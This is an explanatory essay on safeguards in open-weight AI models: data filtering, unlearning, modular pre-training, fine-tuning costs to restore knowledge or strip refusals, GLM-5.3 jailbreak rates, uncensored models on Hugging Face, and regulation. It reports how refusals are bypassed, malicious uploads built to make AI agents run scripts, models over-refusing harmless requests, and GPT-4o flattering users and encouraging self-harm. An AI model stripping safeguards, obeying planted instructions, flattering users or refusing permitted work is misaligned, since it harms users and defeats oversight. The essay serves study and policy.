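A comparison with o3, which dates from April 2025, is much less reassuring now. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. By July 2025, it was treating ChatGPT Agent as having reached that level. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they beat every expert human score on its fixed tests of biology knowledge.

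Newer open models have also come out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares its developer's model, Beam, with twelve open models, including gpt-oss, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights within eleven days, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities by British and American government institutes.

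Estimates from 2024 put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that still holds, the best open models should have passed o3 by spring 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models could let small increases add up to a dangerous level. As open models contain more knowledge, it matters more whether their developers suppressed the hazardous knowledge or left it out.

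### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that never learns a dangerous subject is harder to misuse. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents related to biological threats.

Their filter worked in two stages. A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two suspect terms, and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. Because the keyword list cleared over 90% of documents, few needed the second stage, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main part of pre-training.

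The team tested what the models had learned with questions about harmless biology, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The standard version of this test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance on it. The team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

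They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary text unrelated to biology did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid the main alternative, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. Such harmless training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, but it is unlikely to teach the model virology it never learned.

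The team tried to go further by adding documents containing deliberately false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This didn't work, and it sometimes raised the models' scores, possibly because the documents made them more familiar with the subject in general.

### What a filtered model can still do

A model doesn't need to remember a fact that is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put each one to the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool could supply the missing facts in the same way.

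Anyone who can find information through a model's search tool could also find it without the model. That limits how much the model adds, but one that reads papers quickly and applies them to a particular problem may still save a novice a lot of work. Adding circuit breaking to models trained on filtered data stopped them from using abstracts supplied in the prompt. No combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

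Filtering also works better against knowledge than against behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from pre-training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no special knowledge. If they are right, filtering can make a model unable to help with a particular weapon, but it won't make the model refuse to write a threatening letter.

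### Filtering by the word

When a useful article contains a dangerous paragraph, a document filter must either keep the paragraph or discard the whole article. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes this trade-off as inevitable with filtering and tests a method that confines the unwanted knowledge to particular weights, which the developer then erases. The method removed biology knowledge from a small model with less damage to its other knowledge than filtering caused, but training took more computation.

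In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages, which suggests that models can learn a subject from fragments that a document filter would miss. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

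The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

They also tested the common objection that a model must know about a danger to recognise and refuse it. They trained several models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model with token filtering declined about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. In this experiment, refusal was easier to teach to a model that lacked the knowledge.

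Rathi and Radford think the model learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is simpler than judging harm. But the filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about neurology but decline those about infectious disease would have trouble if it had learned neither subject. A model trained with document filtering also refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

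### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of O'Brien's full-length fine-tuning runs, at ten thousand steps, would cost about $50 in computing. They describe that much training as enough to reverse the safeguard, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted it. On either reading, computing power is not the main obstacle.

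O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expertise. The question sets and documents they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and that material was only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Nobody has measured how good the data would need to be.

Maiwald and colleagues filtered virus proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of ordinary text. Their models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filter mainly affected the ability it was meant to remove. As the models grew, filtered ones improved only about 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect virus proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

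Fine-tuning on the missing proteins, most of which are in public databases, restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in computing, roughly three to six times as much as for a model about a fifth of its size. The cost could become substantial for much larger models, but biological models tend to be small. The tests measured ability with virus proteins in general, not the ability to cause harm.

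Such a project also takes some skill in machine learning, though AI agents may be lowering that barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists helping users remove safeguards from open biological models among the ways AI agents could increase biological risks.

### Unlearning

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. Unlearning is cheaper, because it tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. The developer fine-tunes the model to perform badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. (Tamper-resistant training, such as TAR, often starts from a model treated in this way.)

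A low score after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A better test is how quickly the model relearns the subject, compared with a model that never knew it. Rathi and Radford ran this test with RMU, a widely used method that pushes a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model treated with RMU started with much worse medical performance than the one trained with token filtering, but it caught up with an unfiltered model using only a thirteenth as much medical text.

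In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi tested a method between filtering and unlearning. They removed medical documents from the pre-training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

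| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the two largest sizes, the RMU models did worse on medical questions before fine-tuning than the models with suppression during pre-training. But the RMU models needed only a tenth to a fourteenth as much text to recover. A model's performance at release is evidently a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it needs to recover.

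In the largest model, recovery was about 20 times as slow after suppression during pre-training as after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Two million tokens is still only about as much text as 20 novels.

The results in the filtering-only column look hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*. The filtered model in this table caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while the models in that paper resisted 305 million. The models and filters were different, but the difference in what was measured probably matters most. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, whereas answering factual questions requires particular facts. Reports of how long a filter lasts therefore need to say what the model had to relearn.

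### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control as a goal separate from alignment. They use "alignment" to mean making a model follow human intentions and values. What is appropriate often depends on context, so a question about poisons may be fine in a toxicology class and alarming elsewhere. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, even when someone is trying hard to get around them. Their example of something to limit is detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

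A developer who relies on alignment alone gives users a reason to invent an acceptable context, such as a claim to be writing a textbook. A fixed limit removes that reason because it applies in every context. The distinction between declining to answer and not knowing the answer also helps explain why evidence about refusals can mislead. A model may pass every ordinary alignment test and still contain knowledge that it will reveal after fine-tuning on a few examples.

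Siddiqui and colleagues propose controls on the training data, the model's weights, and the system around the model, such as filters on requests and answers. They want developers to combine all three because each has weaknesses. But if the weights are open, the developer can rely only on the first two. Data controls have to catch nearly every relevant document, and a model may still infer some of the missing information from harmless material.

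They also suspect that capability control, rather than alignment itself, accounts for most of the performance that models lose in safety training. Their main evidence is that safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests, which makes the models less helpful but doesn't necessarily mean they have lost any ability. *Deep Ignorance* observed no damage outside biology, which suggests that removing a narrow subject can do little harm, at least to the surrounding subjects that the tests covered.

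### Knowledge with good and harmful uses

The most serious objection to removing knowledge is that the same facts can be used for good or harm. Knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and people who defend computer networks study the same weaknesses as people who attack them. Siddiqui and colleagues list this among the open problems for capability control. A refusal can at least depend on what the user asked, whereas removed knowledge is unavailable to every user.

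Glarou and Jaggi's results give some idea of the damage to neighbouring subjects. They measured how much less probability a model gave to correct exam answers, on a scale where a higher number means a greater loss. In their largest model, filtering alone caused a loss of 1.27 on medicine, the intended subject, and 0.44 on biology, about a third as much. Adding suppression raised the losses to 4.09 and 0.59, so most of the extra harm was to medicine.

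In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to avoid having to choose one level of knowledge for all users. They add small modules to a model and, during pre-training, direct much of what it learns about each sensitive subject into that subject's module. When the virology module is removed, the model performs much as if it had never trained on virology. Their test model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language.

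In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this method closely matched filtering. It also resisted short attempts to recover the knowledge about as well as filtering did, and better than unlearning did. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the knowledge, as with filtering. A single training run can supply several versions of the model, so supporting five versions took a fifth as much training as five filtered models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for models already divided into specialised parts called experts. The developer removes the experts that hold hazardous knowledge from the public model and keeps the complete model for authorised users.

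This would let a developer publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories through its own servers. Those laboratories would get the knowledge but lose some advantages of an open model, such as privacy and the freedom to modify it. Someone would also have to decide which laboratories qualify, and a researcher without a well-known institution might find it harder to prove they qualify than a large company would.

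## How far to rely on safeguards inside released models

Leaving knowledge out of a model suits subjects that few users need. Computer security isn't one of them, and a model that is good at programming will also contain much of what an attacker wants to know. Trained refusal is then the main safeguard left in the weights. People who accept the same experimental results still disagree about how far developers should rely on refusals.

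Much of the argument in late 2026 concerned GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In the team's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The team works for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the conclusion.

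In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56 of 410, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That is 6,000 times what it cost to retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but still within reach of almost any criminal group.

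### Refusals as protection for ordinary users

One argument for trained refusals is that most people never retrain a model. A person in distress who asks how to hurt themselves gets the model as the developer released it or as a business set it up. Refusals also slow down people with bad intentions who lack the skill or patience to get around them.

How much harm refusals prevent depends on who would have caused it. Suppose 1,000 people each ask for help with something harmful, and 900 of them use the model as released, which refuses 95% of the time. The other 100 use a modified copy that never refuses. If everyone would have done equal harm, refusals prevent about 86% of it. But if the 100 with a modified copy would have done nine-tenths of the harm, refusals prevent less than 10%. Self-harm and casual harassment are probably closer to the first case, and organised crime and weapons closer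 to the second.

The true shares are hard to find out because, as Casper and colleagues point out, open models run on so many machines that nobody can easily track how people use them. Supporters of refusals could still get useful evidence from an experiment that records how many volunteers give up when a model declines a request, how many reword it, and how many look for another model. The results for GLM-5.3 suggest that rewording may sometimes be enough to get past a refusal, in which case refusals are only a slight obstacle even for people who never change the weights.

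### Judging a model as if it had no refusals

The opposing view is that a developer deciding whether to release a model should assume it has no refusals at all, because the decision has to hold for every later version, including those that other people make. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss. People were downloading the larger version of that model more than 3 million times a month.

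Under this rule, a developer has to show that the model would do little damage, or add little to what is already available, once somebody has stripped its refusals. A low attack success rate now counts for little. Developers can still release models under the rule. OpenAI applied something close to it when it retrained gpt-oss to be harmful before release, and then released the model.

People who favour the rule also need to provide evidence, because a high score on a hacking test is not the same as harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), a long-standing defender of open models revisits a claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. When Lambert made that claim, GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little public sign of disaster, so Lambert thought the warnings about open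 models were on course to be proved wrong.

Then "Black October" brought a run of critical software flaws and reported hacks. Lambert largely stands by the claim, but is nervous about it and concedes that "fine" was a poor word for a costly and turbulent period. The episode is hard to interpret because more disclosures can mean that attackers are doing better or that defenders are looking harder, and it is rarely clear which model, if any, an attacker used.

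Lambert also cites an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw. Those steps do separate a laboratory result from a crime, but attackers have been luring people to web pages for decades.

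### Controls on use instead of weights

People who most value openness often accept that anyone can remove an open model's refusals. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, says so and adds that attackers can make an open model more useful to them than a closed one. Saxe concludes that restrictions mostly hurt defenders, because attackers already have capable open models and are unlikely to depend on closed ones, where a dedicated team is watching.

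Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they release it. Saxe would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. Saxe would also have American companies release more open models.

Supporting this argument requires evidence that defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write the fix, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. The argument also applies poorly to biology, because a software company can send out a patch within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can protect people against a new disease that quickly.

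Others care more about who controls the technology than about the balance between attackers and defenders. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The same article contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Like Anthropic, Nvidia has a stake in the outcome, since it sells the chips that open models run on.

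Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, defend open models as part of open-source software, which they call safe, secure and good for economic growth. The comparison is weaker for refusals than for most things, because users want to install an open-source program's security fixes, but somebody who has removed a model's refusals doesn't want them back.

### Downloaded weights and hosted fine-tuning

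Controls on use work best when a company runs the model. If a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, the provider can identify the customer, screen the training data, retest the finished model, monitor its use and shut it down. None of these is reliable alone. Casper and colleagues mention that customers can disguise harmful training data to get it past a filter. But testing the finished model may catch what the filter missed, and monitoring may catch what the test missed. If these three checks each independently missed 30% of harmful cases, fewer than 3% would get past all of them. Real checks miss some of the same cases, so the true figure would be higher.

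A developer that publishes weights gives all this up, and can't apply later research to copies on private machines. By contrast, if someone invents a better test for hidden misbehaviour next year, a hosting company can run it on every customer's model.

A cloud company that hosts GLM-5.3 for its customers can put filters around it, just as Anthropic does around Claude. Rules for hosting companies would therefore reach many businesses that use open models, but not anyone with enough hardware to run the model privately.

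Hosting also has a downside for legitimate users, who have to hand over their data and trust the provider. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, values a local model because nobody can take it away, raise its price or quietly change it. Vonk acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is a worry for the same reason.

### Tampering tests, staged release and tracing

Casper and colleagues propose several measures for open models besides filtered data and tamper-resistant training. Each deals with a different weakness, and none restores the control a company has over a model it hosts.

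Ordinary safety tests examine a model only as shipped. In worst-case tampering tests, the developer modifies its own model as an attacker might and measures the results while it can still change its release plans. These tests have to cover more than fine-tuning, and no standard procedure exists yet, although benchmarks such as TamperBench are a start. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers will be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose. Even a good test only measures the danger, and the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

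Because published weights can't be recalled, a developer might release a model in stages, starting with a small group of testers, then offering the model through its own servers, then allowing hosted fine-tuning, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming has happened. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using hosted fine-tuning this way will typically not want to restrict the training data, because the point is to see what people would do with the weights. A permanent fine-tuning service does need to restrict it. But anyone planning serious misuse has good reason to keep quiet while the developer is watching and wait for the download, so a trial without incidents is better evidence about careless users than about dangerous ones.

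In more technical versions of staged release, a developer can keep part of the model on its own server and give users the rest, so that nobody else holds a complete copy. The two parts then have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer can also release the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, over a thousand times smaller than the larger gpt-oss model.

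Tracing is meant to show where models go after release. An exact copy is easy to recognise because its hash, a short code computed from the file, will match the original's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, used a hash to show that a malicious file from one website was also available on another. But any change to the weights changes the hash, so this method can't identify fine-tuned copies.

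Researchers have tried two other ways to trace modified models. One is to build a watermark into the weights, but fine-tuning, compressing or merging models can make current watermarks undetectable. The other is to infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of possible parents. A single comparison takes little compute, but checking 6,500 modified models against 1,000 possible parents requires 6.5 million comparisons, and new models arrive every day. Tracing can help a platform find copies and help researchers learn what people use them for, but it doesn't disable them.

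Developers have reported little of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tampering tests, and no report mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Some developers may have done more than they reported, and the survey is more than a year old.

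### What platforms allow

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to modify one themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the publication Transformer. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count omits modified models they didn't tag this way. It also doesn't measure how many people use the models or what they use them for.

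It is unclear whether Hugging Face's policy allows these models. The policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that answers everything will write malicious code if asked, but its maker may not have designed it for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine".

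In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, though it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Several models from other people that openly advertised offensive uses also stayed up. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated the models differently. If it decides which models to remove by how uploaders describe them, an uploader can avoid removal by writing a milder description.

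Removing models from a platform has limited effect because users can upload them elsewhere. In 2025, Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that imitate real people, which users had been using to make pornography without those people's consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to download the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. A takedown can still make a model harder to find, which helps if small obstacles deter people. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, objects less to modified models existing than to their being "available to one and all".

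Woodward also accepts that security researchers are among the legitimate users of such models, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research identified the refusal direction, told Transformer he felt "a bit torn" and wants something between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions.

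People who download modified models take a risk themselves. Cornelißen reports on five malicious uploads that a security firm found on Hugging Face, several of them posing as models without restrictions. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three were meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but one was still available elsewhere and had 173 downloads.

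### What the law requires after release

The European Union has the most detailed rules. They have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

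Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and for businesses building on their models. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The Act doesn't require refusals to survive retraining, but a provider could hardly assess the risks of an open model honestly while assuming that nobody will retrain it.

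The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover people who modify a model. As a rule of thumb, they become providers in their own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with 400 billion parameters on a million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸, less than a millionth of the limit. Almost anyone who removes a model's refusals will therefore stay below it, and the duties will remain with the original developer, who has no control over the copy. (Criminal law still applies to whatever people do with the model.)

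In September 2026, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a serious threat for a hosted model. Such an order could also stop the developer of an open-weight model from distributing more copies, but it couldn't bring back the copies people already have.

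American policy is less settled. In June 2026, Lambert and Xu listed a new executive order on reviewing AI models, a proposal in Congress, and a government order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. The government could impose that last restriction only because Anthropic hosts the models. The executive order sets up a voluntary framework and disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it doesn't specify how long a safeguard must last.

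### AI agents and the skill barrier

The difficulty of modifying a model also depends on how much skill it takes, and GovAI's warning about coding agents suggests that this is falling. An agent can install software, start a training run, and diagnose failures, tasks that used to require some experience in machine learning.

Agents may make little difference to refusals where people can already download one of 6,500 modified models without any skill. They matter more for models that nobody has modified yet, where they could shorten the time between a release and the first copy without refusals. They could also matter for models that lack dangerous knowledge, because restoring it takes more work than removing refusals. If the missing material is in public databases, as it was for most of the virus proteins that Maiwald and colleagues filtered out, an agent could collect it and run the training.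 If the material is scattered and partly wrong, someone still has to judge whether the agent has found the right material, which a novice can't do.

An agent may also refuse to help remove a model's safeguards, and if the agent is hosted, its provider can see the request and close the account. Neither barrier exists with an open agent whose own refusals have been removed, so each modified model that is good at programming makes the next one easier to produce.

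The evidence for all this is still indirect. In one of Anthropic's tests, which Vonk describes, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. But the researcher worked for a company that specialises in AI, and the task was hacking, so the test is better evidence that agents save experts time than that they turn novices into experts.

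A direct test could use a harmless subject such as cooking. Researchers would ask people with no background in machine learning, with and without an agent's help, to retrain two models to discuss recipes, one that declines to and one whose training data contained no recipes. They would then compare how many people succeeded and how much time and money it took.

Any result would go out of date, because published weights stay the same while the tools for changing them improve. If undoing a safeguard costs $10,000 today and the cost falls fourfold each year, it would cost about $156 after three years. A developer who relies on retraining being expensive therefore has to estimate its cost for as long as the model will be worth misusing. For a hacking model, that may be only a year or two, until better models replace it and defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. But knowledge of how to make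 a pathogen more dangerous stays useful for much longer.
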